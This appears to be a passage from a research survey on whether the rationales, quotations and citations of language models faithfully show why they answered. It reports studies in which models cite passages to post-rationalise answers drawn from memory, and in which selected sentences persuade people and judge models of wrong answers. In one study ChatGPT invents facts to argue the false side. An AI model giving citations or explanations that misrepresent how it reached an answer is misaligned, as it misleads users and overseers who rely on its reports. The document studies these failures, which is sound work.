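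The order in which a system explains and answers also mattered. When a model wrote only the explanation, a second model picked the right option from it 45% of the time. When one model produced both the answer and the explanation, accuracy was 53%. Wiegreffe and colleagues reason that an explanation has to fit a particular answer, so a model that explains first must already predict the answer implicitly, making the same kind of hidden decision as a model that selects a text span.

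Even the bridge question requires inferences that aren't stated in the passage. A reader has to work out that "the following spring" was in 1975, that 1975 comes before 1980, and that a lifted ban stays lifted unless the city imposes it again. A rationale can contain every relevant sentence without showing whether the system made these inferences.

An answer can also depend on something the passage lacks. If someone asks whether trams could cross the bridge and the passage never mentions trams, no sentence shows that the information is missing, but a system that must always select a sentence will still display one.

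### Controls for a sound test

Kaushik and Lipton recommend reporting question-only and passage-only results for every new dataset and method, and checking how much of the passage a model needs. For rationales, random sentences and a selector that counts shared words are also useful comparisons. If either does nearly as well as the system being tested, the dataset can't show much about the quality of the system's rationales.

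The other controls change the text or the question and check whether the system responds correctly. The table applies them to the bridge passage, for a system that is also allowed to answer "can't tell".

| Change | Correct response | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole passage | Can't tell | The wording of the question gives away the answer, or the system guesses |
| Change the repair date to 1984 | No, with the date in the rationale | The system ignores the date, or uses it without showing it |
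| Remove the repair sentence | Can't tell | The system doesn't connect the date with the end of the ban |
| Replace the cycle lane with "The bridge closed for good in 2003" | Yes, with the same rationale | Irrelevant text affects the selection |
| Add "Lorries could not cross the Aldermere Tunnel in 1980" | Yes, without the new sentence in the rationale | The system matches words instead of facts |
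| Ask when the bridge opened | 1911, with the first sentence as the rationale | The selector pays too little attention to the question |

Besides testing accuracy, changing the date can expose the kind of leak that Oosterhuis and colleagues describe, in which the date affects which text is selected but does not appear in that text. Comparing rationales with gold evidence would reveal this less clearly, because each displayed sentence could count as a partial match.

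These tests need many passages, with several versions of each. The edited passages must still read naturally, or a system may respond to the awkward wording instead of the changed fact. The tests also need questions whose answers depend on the edited facts. For a dataset like MultiRC, researchers would first have to set aside the questions that a model can answer by counting shared words.

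## Language models that answer from quoted passages

Most predictors described so far were small networks trained for a single task, and they mostly had to find the answer in the text. A large language model has also learned many facts in training, so even if it receives only the question and a quoted span, it may answer from memory without using the span.

Suppose the invented Aldermere Bridge were real and a language model's training data included an old newspaper article about it. A selector passes on "Engineers rebuilt the piers in 1974. The city lifted the ban the following spring," and the model answers yes to the question about lorries in 1980. Premise 1 holds, because the model received only the question and these two sentences. But the answer may have come from the article. In that case, premise 2 fails because something outside the rationale determined the answer, and premise 3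 fails because the words of the rationale had no part in determining it.

### Asking without the span and with a changed fact

Two of the controls from the previous section help detect this. A tester can ask the question without the span, or change the repair date in the span to 1984.

| Answer without the span | Answer with the date changed to 1984 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Can't tell | No | The answer depends on the span |
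| Yes | Yes | The answer comes from memory |
| Can't tell | Yes | The model uses the span but ignores the date |
| Yes | No | The model remembers the answer but follows the span if the two conflict |

The last case is the hardest to interpret. With the original date, the model's memory and the span both support the answer "yes", so either could have produced it. Changing the date shows what the model does when memory and the span conflict, but they didn't conflict when it first answered.

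In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave language models 800 questions with five retrieved passages each. When a number, such as a date, appeared in both the passages and the model's answer, they replaced it throughout the passages and asked again. If the model repeated the original number, they counted the answer as coming from memory. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original number without any passages in 220 cases, but it still followed the edited passages in 191 of them. A model's ability to answer from memory is therefore weak evidence that it ignored the passages.

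The share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). It was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. These figures depend on how the tester edits the text. For the largest Qwen model, the share was 8.5% when the new date was two to five years from the original and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years away. The models apparently relied on memory more often when the passage looked wrong. A tester should therefore choose a plausible date that is just far enough from the original to change the correct answer.

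The edit also has to change every copy of the fact. In an earlier version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues left the original dates in the passage titles, where the models could still read them. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, the largest Qwen model gave both the edited number and the one from its memory, with a note that the source seemed to be wrong. The researchers counted these answers as following the passages, but human annotators tended to attribute them to memory. Neither label is complete, because the answers drew on both the passages and the model's memory.

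Testers can rule out memory as the source of an answer by using facts that no model could have learned. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which tests a method for storing documents in a model's parameters, uses passages about invented people and places and first checks that the original model can only guess the answers. It also uses pairs of documents that differ in one made-up fact. These invented facts show whether a model can answer from a text. The paper also uses real passages edited to contradict something the model knows, which show whether it still answers from the text when it remembers a different answer.

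### What three designs guarantee

Language models can supply quotations or citations in several ways, and users may not be able to tell from the output which one a system uses.

| Design | What the model reads when it answers | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Quote first, then answer only from the quotes | The question and the quotes | The rest of the text can affect the answer only through the choice of quotes |
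| Answer from everything and add citations | The question and all the text | Nothing about what produced the answer |
| Answer from everything, then remove parts of the text to see which mattered | The question and all the text | A measurement of how each removal changes the probability of the answer |

Only the quote-first design satisfies premise 1, and none of the three prevents the model from answering from memory.

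### Quoting first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, describe a system that writes longer answers and summaries in three steps. A language model first copies relevant spans from the documents. It then sorts them into groups, one for each sentence it will write. Finally, it writes the text one sentence at a time, choosing each new sentence to maximise

p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁)

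Here s₁ to sᵢ are the sentences the model has already written, and Cᵢ₊₁ is the group of spans for the next sentence. Each sentence's spans serve as its citation.

According to the formula, the model receives only the chosen spans from the documents. In practice, it receives the documents with markers around those spans, and each document ends after its last marked span. The input therefore also includes the unmarked text before and between the spans, so premise 1 does not hold. In the bridge example, the input would include the sentence about the flood and the ban even if the selector had marked only the repair and the end of the ban.

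Slobodkin and colleagues measured how well the system's citations supported its text. When Google's Gemini model answered long-form questions, the cited text supported 78.7% of the sentences, according to an automatic check, compared with 49.8% for a method that writes the answer and its citations together. The average amount of cited text per sentence fell from 2,153 tokens (words or parts of words) to 65. For summaries, support fell from 88.7% to 79.5%. The shorter citations also cut the effort of checking facts by more than half, a benefit to readers that doesn't depend on whether the spans produced the sentences.

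*VeriCite* (2025) also loosens the restriction. It collects statements whose citations have passed a check, and a language model then combines them into a final answer. To avoid ambiguity, the model receives the original passages again at this step, so the answer can draw on uncited text.

An engineer could enforce the restriction by sending the model only the quotes and the question in a new request. But the model that picks the quotes could still make a hidden decision, which could now draw on memory as well as the text. It could also leave out the text that guided its choice, as Llama 3 did with the reversed adjectives.

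One way to test such a system is to edit the quotes after the model has selected them. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes such a test for intermediate results such as checklists and grading rubrics. It uses tasks in which a fixed rule determines the final answer from the intermediate result, so the tester knows how each edit should change the answer. In the bridge example, the tester would change 1974 to 1984 only in the quotes and see whether the answer changes to "no".

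### Exact quotation

Language models sometimes misquote. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow a manual's exact wording.

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a score and picking a token according to these scores. In their method, an opening bracket switches the model into a quotation mode. Let l(v) be the normal score of token v. In quotation mode, the score becomes

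l′(v) = l(v) if v continues an exact quotation or closes the bracket, and −∞ otherwise

A score of −∞ means the model cannot pick that token. For example, after "[Engineers rebuilt the piers in", the model can only continue with "1974" or close the bracket.

Across three language models and four datasets, 98% to 100% of the quotations appeared word for word in the source, compared with 37% to 96% when the same models wrote their quotations freely. The few failures seem to have occurred when the opening bracket was part of a longer token and did not trigger the quotation mode.

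Signé and colleagues call this property faithfulness, but they mean agreement with the source, not an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. A model could copy both sentences about the bridge perfectly and then write "yes" from memory, because the restriction applies only up to the closing bracket.

The quotation can also be the answer itself, as when the model responds to "When did engineers rebuild the piers?" with "[1974]". The model can then write only what appears in the passage, but it may still have used memory to choose 1974 rather than 1911 or 1968. The changed-fact control cannot detect this, because once the tester changes the date to 1984, the model can no longer write 1974 inside the brackets, even if it relied on memory to choose 1974 before.

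*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) has models cite exact snippets instead of whole documents. People and a language model rated whether each snippet supported the claim and was relevant to it. A snippet could get the highest rating for both without having influenced the answer.

### Citations that support an answer without causing it

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. *Post-rationalisation* is their term for a model answering from memory and then looking for a document that seems to agree. For example, a model that has memorised that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a document containing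 that fact without having needed it.

They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. After the model answered a question, they took a short phrase from a cited statement, added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. A phrase like "Emperor penguin" on its own is no evidence for a claim about penguins, so the model should not cite the altered document for that claim. It cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

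Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

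Adding words to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited moved the citation to that passage in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, and in 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% of cases on three other datasets. The control rate was zero, because removing the added words restores the original input and therefore the original citation.

The control matters more for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. The test only includes passages that the model had cited, so if a tester counts any citation of them, the rate is 100% without the planted words. The rate with the planted words is 79% to 90%, but it is high because of how the researchers chose the passages and doesn't show that planting words succeeded.

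Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

A moved citation doesn't show that the answer came from memory, although both studies take it as a sign of post-rationalisation. The model may have read the article about Ledger, answered from it, and then chosen the citation by matching words. The rates also come from passages with bait in them, so they don't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiments do show that similar wording can be enough to make a model cite a passage.

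A study of a model's internal workings supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation. One strong influence was whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

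Van Dort and Heuss then strengthened the parts of the network involved in citing. This restored over 90% of the missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Whether the model cites can therefore change while the answer stays the same, and they conclude that citing and answering can run in parallel. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from questions about a single fact, but it is more direct than evidence from outputs alone.

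In the changed-fact experiment, between 89% and 100% of the answers that the four larger models gave from memory came with a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing about where an answer came from by checking whether it had a citation. The citations for the answers from memory could not support them, because Abbas and colleagues had removed the original number from every passage.

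An automatic support checker nevertheless did no better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then cites whatever text agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, better than it fits their edited passages, where the cited text contradicted the answer. A good checker should have detected that contradiction, so the checker must be partly at fault. But even a perfect checker could not tell whether an answer came from memory or from the passage when both give 1974.

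All these experiments used models that are small or old by current standards. The rise with size in the Qwen family suggests that larger models might answer from memory more often, but Abbas and colleagues did not test any above 14 billion parameters. The methods they tried for detecting such answers automatically require probabilities that commercial systems do not reveal. The changed-fact control requires only editing the passages and asking again, so testers could also apply it to the leading models.

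### Finding the influential text afterwards

Researchers can measure which parts of the text affected a model's answer instead of relying on the model's own citations. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this *contributive* attribution, as opposed to *corroborative* attribution, which looks for text that supports a statement. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, the text may not contain any support for that answer, but a contributive method should still find the misread sentence.

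Their method deletes random sets of sentences and records how likely the model is to give its original answer R each time. A vector v contains a 1 for each sentence that stays and a 0 for each sentence that goes. With C as the context and Q as the question, the quantity they measure is

f(v) = p(R | ABLATE(C, v), Q)

where ABLATE(C, v) is the context after the deletions. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

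log [f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The left-hand side, called the logit, converts a probability into a number that can take any value, which suits a sum better. The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributes to the answer, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of runs low; in one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

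In the invented figures from the section on sufficiency, removing the sentence about the lifted ban reduced the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.35. The logit fell from 2.20 to −0.62, so the sentence would get a weight of about 2.8 if its effect were the same regardless of which other sentences were removed. Removing the sentence about the cycle lane changed the logit by only 0.1.

Random deletions also help when two sentences contain the same evidence. About a quarter of the deletions remove both sentences, so both can receive some weight.

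Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two language models with question-answering and summarisation datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or beat alternatives such as attention weights at finding sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. It also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a text as its most influential part more than 95% of the time.

In another experiment, the model answered again from only the highest-scoring sentences, which improved its answers on two datasets. The final answer comes from a restricted text, as in select-then-predict. But the scores measure support for an answer the model has already given from the full text, so the selection explicitly depends on that first answer.

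Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletions to improve the citations that a model writes. For a statement r and a set of cited sentences E, they calculate two scores:

probability drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

probability hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

These are close relatives of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with logarithms in place of plain probabilities and the sign of sufficiency reversed. In the sum of the two, the terms for the full context cancel out:

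reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

With natural logarithms and the invented probabilities for the bridge, the lifted ban alone scores log 0.80 − log 0.35 = 0.83. Citing the repair as well raises the score to 1.30, while the cycle lane scores −0.48.

The system samples up to ten possible citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can also learn from these choices to write better citations directly. Longer citations tend to score higher, so the researchers added random nearby sentences to some of the rejected citations to keep the model from simply learning to cite more.

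On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of long documents, the citation F1 score rose from 73.8 to 79.1. This score reflects whether the cited sentences support the statement, as judged by another language model. The reward measures the influence of the cited sentences, but the main evidence of success again concerns whether they support the statement.

Deleting text does not remove what a model learned in training, so a model that learned the history of the bridge may give "yes" a probability of 0.97 whatever text remains. Every sentence then gets a score near zero. In principle this is the right result, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues say their method should not credit any source when a model answers from prior knowledge.

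In the changed-fact experiment, however, ContextCite could not distinguish between answers from memory and answers based on the passages. Its AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. Abbas and colleagues suggest that deleting a passage makes every possible number less likely, and that the drop is small whenever another passage or the model's memory can supply the same number. The test included only 35 answers from memory, and ContextCite was not built to make this distinction.

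A more successful method, which compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, reached an average AUROC of 0.79 across six models. But it mainly detects whether the model learned the number in training, not whether it used what it learned to answer. Even at its best setting, more than half of its warnings would be false.

### Asking the model which words mattered

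An easier approach is to ask the model which words were important. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, masked the words that models named and counted how often the answer changed. The table gives the results, in per cent, for models the researchers had trained to judge how two sentences relate.

| Words masked | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 3, 8B | Mistral, 7B |
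|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 33.0 | 22.3 | 16.3 |
| Chosen at random | 26.7 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| Chosen by gradient scores | 46.0 | 46.0 | 41.3 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| All words | 57.3 | 81.3 | 68.7 |

For two of the three models, masking the words they named changed fewer answers than masking random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes named too few words, or words that were not in the text. The researchers also tested two GPT models, but only for agreement with human evidence.

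The bottom row is a version of the no-span control. Before the extra training, masking everything changed less than 2% of the answers from Llama 2 and Mistral, because these models gave nearly every example the same label. No choice of words could have looked important. After training, masking everything still changed only 19% to 30% of the answers on FEVER. A low score for a rationale can therefore mean that the model's answers hardly depended on the text.

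### Checking whether the evidence is enough

A system can also withhold an answer when the quoted text doesn't justify it. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes a system that takes a question, a proposed answer and the retrieved passages, and classifies the evidence as supporting the answer, refuting it or being insufficient. The system shows the user the answer only if it classifies the evidence as supporting and its confidence is high enough.

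A network first judges each passage separately. A simple classifier then combines these judgements, considering the strength of the support, any disagreement between passages and the uncertainty of the judgements. Combining them matters because several passages may each look relevant while a necessary fact is missing. If the only evidence for the bridge question is "The city lifted the ban the following spring," the verdict should be "insufficient" because the repair date is missing. Once that date is added, the evidence supports the answer "yes".

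Qiu and colleagues built a test set of 4,026 examples from HotpotQA by removing facts or changing answers. SURE-RAG had a macro F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A single network that read all the passages together scored 0.89, so SURE-RAG's main advantage over that network is that a developer can see how SURE-RAG produces its verdict. Counting shared words alone scored 0.61, so the test set contains some shortcuts.

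When SURE-RAG answered only the 30% of questions it was most confident about, the evidence failed to support 16% of its answers, compared with 26% for a method that simply averaged the judgements. When each method answered 70% of questions, the rates were nearly the same, at 55% for SURE-RAG and 54% for averaging. SURE-RAG did much worse than GPT-4o at finding unsupported answers in HaluBench, an outside benchmark with longer and more natural answers (F1 scores of 0.33 and 0.74).

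A check like this could prevent one kind of misleading rationale. A model that learned the repair date in training might answer yes and show only the sentence about the lifted ban. The check should reject that answer, even though it is correct, because the reader can't confirm it from that sentence. If the system shows both sentences, the verdict is "supporting" whether the model got the date from the passage or from training, because the check doesn't test how the model reached its answer. Deiseroth and colleagues try to change that process directly by training with misleading context.

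## What a reader can conclude from a convincing span

Premise 4 is that a person who reads the rationale knows why the system answered as it did and can judge whether to rely on it. Suppose a system answers yes to the question about lorries in 1980 and displays "Engineers rebuilt the piers in 1974. The city lifted the ban the following spring." A reader might conclude any of the following:

- The answer is correct.
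- The passage supports the answer.
- The system answered yes because of these two sentences.

The two sentences are good evidence that the passage supports the answer, because the reader can look them up and work out the dates. Agreement with gold evidence supports the same conclusion. The answer could still be wrong if the passage is inaccurate or the selector left something out, such as a second ban in 1978. The reader also can't tell from the two sentences why the system answered yes, because a system that relied on the cycle lane or on memory could display the same ones.

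### Picking sentences for every answer

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, measured how strongly selected sentences can persuade people of right and wrong answers. They start with a *judge*, a model that has learned to answer multiple-choice questions from full passages. Each answer option then gets its own *agent*, a program that looks for the sentences most likely to make the judge choose that option. The agent for option i looks for

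E(i) = the selection E of passage sentences that maximises p(i | E, Q, A)

Here Q is the question, A is the list of options, and p(i | E, Q, A) is the probability that the judge gives option i when it reads only E. Sufficiency uses the same kind of probability, but only for the answer the model gives from the full text. An agent has to support its option even if the judge would never choose it after reading the whole passage.

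An 18-sentence passage has over 260,000 possible selections, so the agents search greedily. At each step t, the agent tries every sentence s and adds the one that maximises

p(i | E(i, t − 1) ∪ {s}, Q, A)

where E(i, t − 1) is what it has picked so far. Choosing three sentences this way takes only about 50 trials. For the bridge passage, the agent for "no" would probably pick the sentence about the flood and the ban, and the agent for "yes" the sentence about the lifted ban.

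Some agents simply pick the sentence whose words are most similar to their answer. Others are neural networks that learn to predict each sentence's effect on the judge, which avoids running the judge on every candidate. Perez and colleagues trained one version to predict which sentence the search would pick, another to predict the resulting probability p(i), and a third to predict the increase in that probability. This training doesn't require the correct answers, because the agents only have to predict the judge's behavior. The researchers thought learned agents might also be less likely to pick sentences that raise the probability through some quirk of the judge but mean little to people.

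The agents can also compete. In the *free-for-all* version, every agent adds a sentence to a shared pool at each turn, choosing the one that most helps its own option given what is already there. In the *round robin* version, the agents meet in pairs, and the judge reads an equal number of sentences from each. An option's final score is its average probability over its pairings:

(1 / (n − 1)) · Σ_{j ≠ i} p(i | E(i) ∪ E(j), Q, A)

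where n is the number of options.

The experiments used RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese students, and DREAM, a similar set based on dialogues. Teachers wrote the wrong options to be plausible, so the agents arguing for those options could make a plausible case. In early trials on SQuAD, the agents learned to persuade the judge only of the correct answer. A supporting sentence is therefore better evidence of correctness when the passage offers no plausible alternative.

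### How the sentences changed people's answers

In the first test with people, participants saw a question, its options and one sentence that an agent had picked to support its option. They did not know whether that option was right. The table shows how often they chose that option across 100 RACE questions.

| Sentence shown | Agent's answer was right, % | Agent's answer was wrong, % |
|---|---|---|
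| None | 52.5 | 15.8 |
| Picked by the best learned agent, which predicts p(i) | 74.6 | 31.1 |
| Picked by people | 75.1 | 30.4 |

The learned agent was about as persuasive as people given the same task. Its sentences increased how often right answers were chosen by 22 points and how often wrong answers were chosen by 15 points, nearly doubling the rate for wrong answers.

These figures also show that a convincing span is weak evidence for its answer. Each question had one agent supporting the right answer and three supporting wrong ones. When people chose an agent's answer after reading its sentence, that answer was right about 44% of the time (74.6 out of 74.6 + 3 × 31.1), compared with 52.5% when they saw no sentence. Agreement with a real question-answering system would be more reliable, because such a system is right more than one time in four. But a sentence picked to support an answer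 can still make agreement a weaker sign that the answer is correct.

A selected sentence can sway a model at least as easily as it can sway a person. In one DREAM dialogue, two people discuss how machines might one day resemble humans, and the question is what they are talking about. The options are computers in the future, people's imagination and possible changes in the future. For each option, the search found a sentence that made the judge model more than 99% confident in that option. Each sentence would get an excellent sufficiency score if the judge model had chosen the matching option.

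In the second test, participants saw the sentences from all the agents together, about a fifth of the passage. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. Ranges cover two ways of measuring similarity.

| Text shown | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 82.3 | 93.0 |
| Sentences picked by people | 73.5 | 82.3 |
| For each option, the sentence most similar to it | 73.2 | 77.0–77.3 |
| For each option, the learned agent's choice (predicting p(i)) | 71.6 | 77.8 |
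| For each option, the choice from a search with a smaller judge | 69.9 | 83.8 |
| For each option, the choice from a search with a larger judge | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| Sentences most similar to the question alone | 69.2–69.7 | 77.5–79.1 |
| The first sentences of the passage | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| None | 52.5 | 43.3 |

Reading three or four sentences of a RACE passage improved people's accuracy about 70% as much as reading the full passage. The best result, 73.2%, came from agents that chose sentences only by comparing words, so they didn't need to persuade a neural judge. Choosing sentences by their similarity to the question alone, which favours no answer, scored only about four points lower, and with 100 questions that difference could be chance.

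On DREAM, the larger judge led to worse results than the smaller one. Perez and colleagues trace this to the first test, where searching with the larger judge had found more persuasive sentences for wrong answers and less persuasive ones for right answers.

Selected sentences also helped a model trained only on short RACE passages. On long passages, it scored 44.1% with the full text and up to 50.2% with sentences chosen by competing agents. It scored 44.7% with random sentences, so the shorter input alone does not explain the gain.

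Selected text can therefore help people and models answer, or lead them to a wrong answer. The study concerns whether an answer is correct and whether the text supports it. Because the researchers assigned each agent its answer in advance, the study doesn't address why a model gave an answer.

### Do highlights and sources help people catch wrong answers?

Users of a real system see its answer with the supporting text and have to decide whether to accept the answer. Several later experiments measured how well people do this.

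The user study closest to testing a highlighted rationale is in *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought; Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025). A language model repeats the question with the key facts marked, then marks where its written reasoning uses those facts. In the study, 63 students checked arithmetic and reading-comprehension answers, with up to two minutes for each. Half saw the highlights, and half saw the same answers without them.

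Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented AI system. Some answers came with a written explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims with the help of Wikipedia passages, an explanation from ChatGPT, or both. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the extracted facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs from it, and a third had only an explanation from a second AI.

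The table shows how often people reached the correct verdict, in per cent, without and then with each kind of help. The figures for Irons and colleagues are approximate, calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates they report.

| Experiment | Comparison | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Plain reasoning → highlighted reasoning | 79 → 84 | 72 → 55 |
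| Kim and colleagues | Answer only → with explanation | 67 → 78 | 22 → 17 |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only → with source links | 67 → 73 | 22 → 32 |
| Si and colleagues | Claim only → with explanation | 61 → 87 | 49 → 35 |
| Si and colleagues | Claim only → with passages | 61 → 79 | 49 → 54 |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article → explanation | 91 → 98 | 74 → 40 |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article → three paragraphs | 91 → 84 | 74 → 81 |

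Highlights and explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Links and source passages helped people reject wrong answers, or at least did no harm. Kim and colleagues' participants had low accuracy when the AI was wrong, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.

Students also took 47 seconds per answer with the highlights, instead of 62. But on these figures, the highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about three-quarters of the time. The results varied widely between students, so the small gain when the model was right may be due to chance.

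According to Irons and colleagues, the contrast arises because retrieved paragraphs spare people the search but leave the judgement to them, while an explanation also recommends a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result for difficult fact-checks. Showing only the evidence that an AI assistant had found, alongside search results, raised human accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

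A select-then-predict rationale is source text, but the system has chosen it to lead to a particular answer. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a search similarly picked the paragraphs whose words best matched the AI's answer, even if that answer was wrong. People still caught most of the errors, but they had three whole paragraphs, and the researchers had made up the wrong answers, for example by placing a Scottish study in Canada. A paragraph that matched the wrong answer could still give the true location. If a system answers no to the bridge question and shows only the sentence about the flood and the ban, nothing in that sentence contradicts the answer.

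Evidence also helps only if people read it. Kim and colleagues found that participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. Yet links raised their confidence in their final answers even when the AI was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues said that explanations with quotations looked convincing, including some with wrong quotations or reasoning.

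In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents beside each AI verdict. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research, and they used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents helped. It does show that explanations can replace reading, since 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

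### Showing evidence for rival answers

One way to address these problems is to show the best evidence for each answer. For the bridge question, the reader would see both the ban and its end, and could work out that the later sentence overrides the earlier one. The reader has to weigh misleading selections, unlike in training with Morgana, where the model learns to resist them.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They used stories of about 5,000 words and narrowed each question to the correct option and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen professional writers each argued for assigned options, right or wrong, and quoted one to three short snippets in support. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their option.

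The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets for both options, and some saw the snippets and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and snippets. The arguments had no clear benefit, and a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

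Snippets for rival answers therefore helped, which fits the results of Perez and colleagues. But every group with snippets saw them for both options, so the experiment doesn't show that showing both sides was the reason. The snippets may have directed hurried readers to the relevant part of a long story. Parrish and colleagues also warn that the time limit was artificial and that the two arguments did not respond to each other. They added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but people did about equally well with and without the arguments.

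Si and colleagues had ChatGPT explain why a claim was true and also why it was false, and showed people both texts. When ChatGPT's ordinary one-sided explanation was wrong, seeing both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56%. When it was right, seeing both sides lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73%, partly because ChatGPT could write a convincing case for the false side by inventing facts. The one-sided explanation was right for 78% of the claims, so the loss outweighed the gain. People who saw plain passages instead did about as well as those who saw both sides when the one-sided explanation was wrong (54%), and somewhat better when it was right (79%).

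Exact quotations would prevent invented facts, but not selective quotation. In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the writers quoted real sentences to support wrong answers too.

Other results are more favourable. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as the debating models became stronger. When each side gave only one speech, judges were more accurate with models trained for debate than with models trained to argue separately, although they saw the same format in both cases.

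*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests one reason why results on debate are mixed. In earlier work on reading comprehension, debate helped most when the judge could not see the passage, so part of the benefit may come simply from giving the judge evidence from it. A reader is in a similar position if a select-then-predict system shows only the selected span.

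Their own experiments used language models as judges of programming and logic answers, with everything visible. A second model, the critic, said whether it agreed with a proposed answer and why. This improved the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising errors and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement. Opposing evidence seems to help when its source is more capable than the judge and the judge checks it, though five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

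Displaying evidence for rival answers can't show why a system chose one of them. If the system always displays the best sentence for yes and the best sentence for no, the reader sees the same two sentences whichever answer the system gives.

### Can readers predict what the model will do next?

A person who knows why a system gave an answer should be able to predict some of its other answers. Researchers call this *simulatability*. Zheng and colleagues tested a version of it by asking students to recognise a selector's real choices, and the students could barely do it.

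*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a larger test built on the same idea. It asks language models yes/no questions about invented scenarios, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so no one can predict a model's answer just by knowing the correct one. In passage-based question answering, a person who knows that lorries could cross the bridge in 1980 will predict that an accurate system answers yes, even if they don't understand the system.

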